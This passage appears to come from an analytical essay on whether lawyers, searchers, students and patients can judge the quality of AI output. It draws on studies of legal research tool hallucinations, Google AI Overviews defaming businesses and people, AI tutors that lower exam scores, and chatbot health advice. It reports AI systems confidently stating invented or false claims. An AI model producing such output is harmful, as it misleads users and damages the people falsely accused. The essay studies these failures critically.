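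The lawyer who pays the fine usually knows which tool she used and can stop using it, but everyone else learns only that some AI model made up a case. In both Pfefferkorn's sample and Vaquill's, about half of the named tools were versions of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT is also very widely used. Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries named a product sold specifically to lawyers. A buyer can't tell from these numbers which product is safest without knowing how often lawyers use each one.

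Courts occasionally name the product. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court removed a lawyer from a case without pay after he used Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, could lose some customers because of a published opinion like that.

Developers also have an indirect reason to make their tools more accurate. Lawyers who fear sanctions must spend time checking a tool's output, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes is worth more to them. Companies that sell legal research saw this early, and several began to advertise accuracy before anyone outside the companies had measured it.

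### Testing the tools sold to lawyers

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model along with the user's question. This should make the model less likely to invent a case, but the search may find the wrong document, or the model may misread the right one.

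In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to these tools and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers accurate, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

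In a trial question excluded from these results, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Looking up the citation would not have revealed the error, because *Casey* is a real decision. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but a citation can link to a real document even when the answer based on it is wrong.

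Lawyers can judge a single answer well and still struggle to compare products. Suppose one tool is wrong 17% of the time and another 33%, and a lawyer carefully checks ten answers from each. There is about a 28% chance the better tool will make at least as many errors in her sample as the worse one. A few hundred test questions would identify the better tool much more reliably, but few small firms could check that many answers. Magesh and colleagues also found that legal AI products have far more restrictive conditions of use than AI systems in other fields, which makes independent testing harder.

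Magesh and colleagues tested products from 2024, so their figures should not be applied to today's. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reported that ChatGPT and three legal research products all scored higher than a group of lawyers on a set of research questions. Those products did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that Magesh and colleagues had tested. In its own test, Harvey found subtler faults in newer models, including reliance on decisions that courts had set aside. Neither company repeated the 2024 test, so their results don't show how far the error rate has fallen.

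### Advice that never reaches a court

Most legal questions never lead to a court filing. Someone asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep the deposit, or whether she is owed overtime, and acts on the answer. No opponent or judge reviews it, so for her the answer is close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it.

Whether anyone discovers a mistake depends partly on whether it encourages or discourages a lawsuit. If the chatbot wrongly tells an employee that he has a strong claim, he may sue, and his employer's lawyers will soon explain what is wrong with the claim. If it wrongly tells him that he has no claim, he goes back to work and the deadline for suing passes. He may even be grateful for the advice. Mistakes that discourage a lawsuit will therefore almost never appear in Charlotin's database, although those that encourage one can.

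People can often tell AI legal advice from a lawyer's, but they don't necessarily prefer the lawyer's. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people who had no legal training. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer, and a second experiment repeated the result. In the third, participants identified the source slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

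The participants' preference shows that a developer can win customers with advice that reads well, whether or not it is sound. They were not facing real legal problems, though, and their preference doesn't show that the model's advice was worse.

Many of these customers would not otherwise have had a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that some plaintiffs and small firms have won cases with AI's help, including one with a $27.5 million verdict. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may be right to keep using a chatbot that makes mistakes a lawyer would not, because imperfect advice may be much better than none.

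Customers can't easily check such advice, but a regulator can check what the seller claims about it. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and the final order, issued in early 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also barred the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The Commission could bring the case without finding a customer who had lost a dispute through bad advice, because its complaint was that DoNotPay had not tested its claim.

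## Do embarrassing search answers lead to accurate ones?

Millions of people see search answers and can share the ridiculous ones, though nobody checks them the way an opposing lawyer checks a brief. In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. Users soon began mocking them. Google develops the model and runs the search engine, so users' complaints did not have to pass through another company, as complaints about support chatbots often do.

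### How Google makes an AI Overview

AI Overviews work much like the legal research tools from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, except that the language model writes its answer from web pages that Google's ranking systems find. Google adds links so readers can find out more. In *AI Overviews*, a post published soon after the launch, Google said it built the feature to show only information that top search results support.

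A search answer can still be wrong if the pages it draws on are bad. Some questions have few serious pages about them, so the search may find only a joke. The model can also misread a good page or misunderstand the question.

A third kind of error combines true statements into a false one. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* gives the example of a German court reporter whom Microsoft's Copilot described in 2024 as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. His name appeared beside those crimes because he had written the articles. A reader who followed the links in such an answer would find real reports of the crimes and might feel reassured that the answer was correct.

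### Glue and rocks

The most notorious Overview suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce, advice that came from a discussion forum. Fortune (2024) also quotes one that recommended "eating the right rocks" for their minerals. Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Almost nobody had searched for advice on eating rocks before, and few serious pages discussed it.

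About two weeks after the launch, Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements. It limited the use of satire and of forum posts that might mislead people, and it tried to stop Overviews from appearing for nonsensical questions. The glue advice may have continued after these changes, since Fortune's article of 12 June has a section headed "'Glue in pizza' remains strong".

Public ridicule worked quickly here because readers needed no expertise to recognise the mistakes and knew whose product had made them. But it was unreliable evidence. Google said many of the screenshots were fake, including some showing dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

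Ridicule also drew attention to the funniest errors, which were not necessarily the most common or harmful. The changes Google described mostly affected when an Overview appeared and which pages it used. They could prevent another embarrassing answer about rocks without making answers to ordinary questions more accurate. Google said its tests found Overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, but it gave no accuracy rate. It also reported that Overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so a wrong date would not count.

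### Mistakes that sound reasonable

A wrong death toll for an earthquake is not laughable, and most readers cannot tell that it is wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to look for errors like this. They tested chat assistants, not AI Overviews, but both answer questions from web sources.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of four assistants, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant had confused opinion with fact or added its own opinions.

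| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

An accurate answer could count towards the 45% if it linked to the wrong article. Only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, which are also likely to be hard for readers to check.

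The assistants seem to have improved. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The broadcasters had some reason to be strict, since they compete with these assistants for audiences and their own journalists did the rating, but strictness would not easily explain the improvement. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

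AI companies may not bear all the consequences of these mistakes, because the news sources they summarize can also lose trust. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions and answers. The Times reported, in an article carried by the Miami Herald, that Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google replaced the Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3 between the two tests.

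At the February rate, a million answers to such questions would include 90,000 wrong ones, down from 150,000 in October. Search Engine Land applies the February rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimates tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an Overview and that the average search is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

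Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes", according to the technology news site The Decoder. It objected that people don't search for questions like these and that some of SimpleQA's official answers are wrong. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of their SimpleQA results on a version that Google corrected. This largely answers the complaint about wrong official answers, but the corrected version is a selection of the same questions, so it doesn't show how often Overviews are wrong on everyday searches.

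Oumi also examined whether the linked pages supported what the Overviews stated. It could do this for 1,609 of the February answers.

| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct, and the links supported every claim | 39% |
| Correct, but the links did not support at least one claim | 52% |
| Wrong | 9% |

Oumi could compare both versions of Gemini on 158 questions. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. An unsupported claim may still be true, and Google may have used text that it didn't link to. AI models also did most of the judging, with people checking a small sample. Even so, the answers became more accurate while the links became less useful for checking them, which is what we would expect if a company focuses more on what users notice. But a single change of model, measured on so few questions, can't establish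 that commercial pressure was the cause.

### How often readers open the links

Pew Research found that when a search showed an AI summary, users clicked a link inside it 1% of the time, according to Search Engine Journal. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those searches, compared with 15% of searches without a summary.

If readers are no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, they open a link in the summary for about 900 of the 90,000 wrong answers in every million. They click an ordinary search result after about 7,200, though many of those clicks are for other purposes. Some readers may notice a mistake without clicking, because they know the subject or find out later. A low click rate also matters less for trivial questions. But these figures suggest that most readers accept an answer or move on without checking its sources.

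Many people see little need to check AI answers. The BBC found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Google said in 2024 that AI Overviews made people more satisfied with their search results, but those satisfied people may well include some who never discovered that their answer was wrong. Users also pay nothing for the answers, so those who do discover a mistake can't ask for a refund or a lower price and can only complain or search elsewhere.

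### Two publishers accused of running a scam

On 20 January 2026, somebody searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It also warned about subscription traps and advised readers to be extremely careful.

The publisher has 12 brands, and its subsidiary GeraMond publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The Overview named both the publisher and GeraMond and linked them to unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

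The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address, and referred the lawyers to an online form. They submitted the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar answer. On 24 February Google asked for more information. A later version of the Overview included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company.

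On 28 May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, as a search engine does, and had to act only when someone told it about an obvious violation. It also pointed to negative reviews of the shop and said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

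The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement. The text had its own wording and structure, and it made accusations that did not appear on any of the linked pages. Google controlled the system and could have compared the text with those pages. The court also saw no reason for readers to doubt an answer that seemed complete, and noted that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Canadian tribunal had reasoned similarly about Air Canada's chatbot.

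The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusations. If Google had to correct only obvious falsehoods, a business might be unable to stop a false accusation that took some investigation to disprove.

Google said it would appeal, but the parties settled out of court before a higher court could decide. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* reports that neither side would explain why or say whether the settlement included a payment. The law therefore remains unclear. The Decoder reports that in early June a Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. But that was a trademark dispute, and the Overview had accurately repeated what other websites said.

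### Why a business complains when a reader does not

The publishers knew immediately that the accusations were false, because they knew their own business. Readers searched for the shop because they didn't know whether to trust it. Any who then bought their history magazine elsewhere probably thought Google had saved them from a scam.

The publishers also had much more to lose than any one reader. If the Overview led 2,000 readers to abandon orders worth €50 each, the publishers would lose €100,000 in sales, enough to justify hiring a lawyer, while each reader would only have to shop somewhere else. The publishers were therefore more likely to notice the error and act on it, but they had no purchases to withhold, so they needed a court to make Google respond.

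Kumari's *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?* describes a similar American case. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google over an Overview that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The installer says that none of the cited sources contained that claim and that it lost business because of the answer.

Two other German cases suggest that a complaint may achieve little until a court gets involved. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered Google to stop showing customer criticism that an Overview had invented about a business. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), Google had ignored the business's request to remove it. The court required Google to respond once someone had shown specifically that a statement was false, but did not make it liable for every error.

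In August 2026 a doctor learned that AI Mode, a part of Google Search that writes longer answers, was attributing another professor's criminal conviction to him. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the doctor wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake, but Google declined to act. On 24 September, less than a month after he discovered the answer, a court in Aachen ordered Google to stop attributing the conviction to him. The court did not hear from Google first, and Google can still challenge the order.

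Google responded faster to worldwide mockery of its answer about glue than to detailed complaints from people it had defamed. It probably resists complaints less often than these court cases suggest, because people whose complaints it resolves promptly have no reason to sue.

Wrong health answers mainly harm the people who read them, so there may be no business with a reason to complain. Kumari reports that Google removed some health summaries after experts pointed out inaccurate medical information. Google had already said in 2024 that it had strong safeguards for health topics and was adding more. Experts can recognise errors that patients would miss, but they first have to find the summaries that contain them, and patients may word the same question in many ways. Removing a summary stops people from reading that mistake, but it doesn't make the model better at answering the next question.

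## Can students tell whether an AI tutor is teaching them?

In education, even a correct answer can do harm if it spares a student the work that would have taught her something.

A student may want a finished assignment or lasting knowledge from an AI tool. She can judge the assignment almost at once, since she can see that it is done and soon gets a mark. To judge what she has learned, she needs to take a test without AI, and even then she won't know how she would have done with a different tutor or none. The assignment is therefore an experience good, while lasting knowledge is closer to a credence good. Fortune (2026) cites a College Board survey in which 84% of American high school students said they used AI for homework. That figure doesn't show which they wanted, but a company could keep many of them as customers by supplying only finished assignments.

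### Better practice, worse exams

In autumn 2023, researchers gave AI tutors to students at a large Turkish high school and measured both practice and learning. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025.

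The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes or with one of two AI tutors.

GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its instructions were to help the student solve the problem, and it usually gave the solution to anyone who asked. GPT Tutor used the same model, but its instructions included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. It was also instructed to give hints and never the full solution.

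The table uses estimates from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each AI group's score is the average score for books and notes plus the estimated effect of that group's tutor.

| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for two groups | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

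Most students with GPT Base seem to have copied its answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. When it tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem but did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. If they had studied the wrong method, they would probably have repeated it in the exam.

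After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they had learned and how well they had done. Students with GPT Base rated themselves about as highly as those with books, although they had done worse. Students with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their results, although they scored about the same as those with books. Like the programmers who believed AI had made them faster, these students overestimated how much it had helped them.

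The researchers also asked how many minutes of the exam students would give up to have AI help during it, which is close to asking what they would pay for it. Compared with students who had used books, those who had used GPT Base would give up about two more minutes, and those who had used GPT Tutor nearly four more. Their choices may have been reasonable, since AI help would probably have raised their exam scores. But they valued the tools for solving problems, whether or not the tools had taught them anything.

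Students seemed to value GPT Tutor at least as much as GPT Base, which is encouraging for careful developers. But staff stopped them from opening other websites, whereas a student at home who tires of hints can get the full solution from another chatbot within seconds.

The experiment covered one subject at one school, and each exam came right after practice, so the exams didn't measure lasting knowledge. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, so copying its answers would raise practice marks even more.

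### When learning feels worse

Students misjudged their own learning before AI tutors existed. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to active or passive teaching. The passive classes were lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, and both groups covered the same material with the same handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less.

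In interviews, some students complained that active learning felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors, according to The Hechinger Report. A polished lecture makes the material seem easier than it is, and a chatbot's fluent explanation may do the same. A student who follows every line of a worked solution can easily assume they could write it themselves.

But students sometimes prefer the better teaching. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compared explaining a student's error with a Socratic dialogue, in which the AI tutor asked questions until the student found the answer. Students in the dialogues scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those given explanations on questions like the ones they had practised. The dialogues took nearly twice as long, yet students found them more interesting and less frustrating.

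A company whose tutor teaches well can therefore also please its customers. But the company couldn't tell from their satisfaction alone whether it had built something like the Socratic tutor or something like GPT Base.

### What the better tutors did

The best-known success came from Harvard in the same autumn as the Turkish experiment. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the physicists Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active classes. Kestin and Miller had also worked on the 2019 study, so they were comparing the tutor with a method they already knew to be good. Each of 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and one in class. According to Playtech.ro's *AI la facultate*, the median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and the median time was 49 minutes with the AI and about 60 in class. Students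 also said they felt more engaged with the AI.

The Harvard tutor took students through a planned lesson in stages. KQED reports that the tutor was instructed to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer, and that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class. GPT Tutor also had teachers' notes, but it helped only when students asked about problems they were already doing.

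Several trials published in 2026 also found benefits. The largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised, in-person exams without AI. *StudentBench* (2026) measured 2,383 people's progress on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. AI tutoring produced gains statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors. One AI tutor achieved this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

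Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 165 British pupils got help with mathematics by text. For some, a Google model called LearnLM drafted the replies and human tutors checked them. These pupils solved new problems on later topics 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The model had detailed records of what each pupil had studied and struggled with.

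GPT Tutor withheld answers and exam scores didn't rise, so withholding answers was not enough. It isn't always necessary, either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students textbook material to study for an exam that rewarded good scores. AI tutoring raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who first had to read alone. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* mentions an American experiment in which undergraduates used a chatbot to learn an unfamiliar topic and still had an advantage a week later. A student preparing for a test has a reason to learn from the answers she gets, while a student with homework due tomorrow may only need to copy them.

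Students can't see some improvements in an AI tutor's design. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* describes a trial in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students learned to program with the same AI tutor. Half got problems in a fixed order, and half got problems chosen to suit their progress. The second group did better on the final exam. Students in the first group had no way of knowing that a better sequence existed, so they couldn't have complained about theirs.

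### Exams come late and don't name the product

Exam boards are competent evaluators with no stake in which tutor a pupil uses, but their results come late. In England, pupils take GCSEs, the national exams at about age 16, in May and June and get their grades in August. A pupil who starts using an AI tutor in September waits eleven months for her grades, and by then she has finished the course.

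In a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, homework scores rose by 18% among those who used AI, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months compared with those of non-users, IBTimes UK reports. Over two years, their entrance exam results fell by 18% to 24%. About 80% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Those who used AI but took as long as other pupils lost comparatively little. Pupils were not assigned to use AI at random, so those already losing interest in school may have been more likely to use it. The AI users would have had a warning from their monthly exams, long before the entrance exams, if they had connected their results with AI.

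It is hard for a single student to connect a lower exam mark to an AI tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the harm from GPT Base at 0.19 standard deviations. A student at the 50th percentile who lost that much would fall to about the 42nd, and could easily blame a hard exam or a bad night's sleep. She may also have used several AI tools, a textbook and a teacher. The exam board knows her mark but not which of these she used.

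Parents have even less information than students about whether an AI tutor is teaching. Many already pay for teaching, and 62% of the students in the Turkish experiment had private tutors. But the first evidence most parents see is homework, which AI can improve whether or not their child is learning.

Teachers can judge this better than students can, because they can set a short test without AI or ask a pupil to explain an answer she handed in. They also choose how a tool fits into lessons, as the instructors at the 19 universities did. But teachers can be tempted by shortcuts too. FutureEd reports on a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey. The lead researcher thinks some of them may have used AI to produce lesson materials with very little input of their own, and that the results weren't good enough. A teacher who relies on AI in that way may be less likely to notice when pupils do the same.

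### What schools learn before they buy

A school can compare many pupils, but often too few to detect a tutor's effect. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations. A simple randomised trial would need about 390 pupils with the tutor and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. The school would need fewer pupils if it adjusted for earlier scores, and more if it randomised whole classes instead of individual pupils.

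The effect may also be much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Access to Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A simple trial would need about 3,200 pupils in each group to detect an effect of 0.07 standard deviations.

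Even a school that detected the gain might credit the AI tutor when most of the gain may have come from the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low note that the improvement was similar to that from Khan Academy's exercises without AI. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake.

Schools can measure use much more easily than learning, and sellers supply the figures. LearnWise AI's *191,283 AI Study Sessions* (2026), a press release from a company that sells AI tutoring to universities, advertises a 99.4% "resolution rate". LearnWise counts a conversation as resolved if the AI produced a working answer without an explicit failure. GPT Base would probably have scored well on that measure, because it almost always gave an answer. None of the press release's three main findings is about exam results.

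It still helps to know how much pupils use a tutor, because it can't teach pupils who ignore it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. Half of 6,000 Arizona middle school pupils solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins. Those pupils did better in year-end tests than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But they may have used it more because they were more motivated, so a school that chose Goblins on this evidence might be paying for a tutor that did little to raise these pupils' scores.

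There is little published evidence on why schools adopt or drop AI tutors. One detailed case comes from the University of Maryland, whose provost asked researchers to test an AI study assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, they randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. Playtech.ro reports that among students taking the same courses, those with access had final grades 4.12 points out of 100 lower than those without. Across the full sample of 2,379 students, the gap was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

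Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it harmed nobody else, users would have had to lose about 28 points on average to lower the overall average by 4.12, which is hard to believe. Access may have changed how other students worked or how instructors taught, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance. The trial is a good reason to delay a wider launch, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the assistant did.

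Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that 40 courses still have access to such assistants, and that their instructors have received the findings and advice on using AI. The university had developed the assistant itself, so no outside tutoring company lost a sale because the university was cautious.

Few schools could use this kind of research to choose a product. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers often assess how well AI tutors conduct a lesson, much less often whether people learn from them, and least often whether people remember what they learned. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in its previous review. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

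Trials also take so long that the product may have changed by the time the results appear. Maryland tested its assistant in autumn 2025 and published the results in October 2026. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that schools run short randomised trials themselves, and reports a test of the method on Medly, a commercial tutor for GCSE science. If many schools pooled their results, they could detect effects too small for any one school to find, and do so before they had to renew a contract.

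## Can users tell good health advice from bad?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually learns only that the headache went away, which would probably have happened whatever advice she got. A pupil gets more feedback, because she eventually receives an exam mark, even if she can't tell what earned it.

### Most people get better anyway

Most everyday complaints clear up on their own, and users can't see how they would have fared with different advice, so a recovery is weak evidence that the advice was good. The harm from bad advice can also take time to appear. A man who is wrongly assured that a changing mole is harmless may not discover the cancer for a year, and by then he may have forgotten the conversation.

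Suppose 100 people consult a good adviser and another 100 consult a poor one. In each group, 90 people recover whatever advice they get, and the other 10 recover only if they get the right advice. The good adviser gives the right advice to 8 of those 10, and the poor adviser gives it to 2. If everyone who recovers is satisfied and nobody else is, the good adviser has a satisfaction rate of 98% and the poor one has 92%, even though the poor one failed four times as many people who needed the right advice.

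A single user learns even less. If she starts by thinking her adviser is equally likely to be the good one or the poor one, recovering raises the chance that she has the good one from 50% to only 51.6%. She would need roughly 200 cases from each adviser to tell them apart reliably from recoveries alone, which would take about 17 years per adviser at one question a month.

A pleasant manner can easily outweigh the difference in quality. If a brusque but good adviser satisfies 90% of the people who recover, and a charming but poor one satisfies 97%, the good adviser satisfies 88 people and the poor one 89. A company with millions of users has enough cases to see which advice works better, but it typically collects a rating when the chat ends, before anyone knows who will recover.

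Some health uses of AI are easier to check than others. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, mentions summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor can correct a mistake in either at the next visit. Using AI to decide whether to see a doctor is riskier, because bad advice may prevent the visit that would have exposed it.

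### When people asked a model for help

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this decision on 1,298 British adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose one of five responses ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

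The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three AI models or to join a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
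| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which would mean a success rate of about 47% if a third of the AI users succeeded. The control group also named more of the serious conditions. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Participants chose the best response 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing and an average of 56% for the models alone.

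Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

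Participants were then poor at choosing among the models' suggestions, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident." The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In participants' final lists, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or think harder about the answer. The conversations also took place between August and October 2024, with models that developers have since replaced. Newer models may be better at drawing out symptoms, but the experiment shows that a model's medical knowledge poorly predicts what its users take away. It also shows why customers might not leave, since the AI users had no way of seeing that a search engine might have served them better.

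### Inaccurate answers are convincing

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise bad medical answers. Researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that doctors had answered on a health website. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. About 100 members of the public then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

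| | Doctors | Accurate AI | Inaccurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the AI's inaccurate answers a little below its accurate ones, so they may have noticed a difference. But they rated the inaccurate answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were about equally willing to follow either. In a separate experiment, about 100 other people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

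GPT-3 is long obsolete, the participants were not ill, and "inaccurate" included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Some of the doctors' replies were terse and full of typing errors, which may explain much of why they did poorly. As with legal advice, clear writing can persuade people whether or not the content is sound.

Physicians weren't neutral judges either. Those who knew which answers came from AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while those who didn't know saw no significant difference. An outside evaluator therefore needs to judge answers without knowing which came from AI.

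### Testing ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to ChatGPT and ask about them. *Nature Medicine* published the first independent safety test on 23 February. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, wrote 60 cases and had three physicians decide how urgent each was (*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). They tried every case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or insurance, which produced 960 answers.

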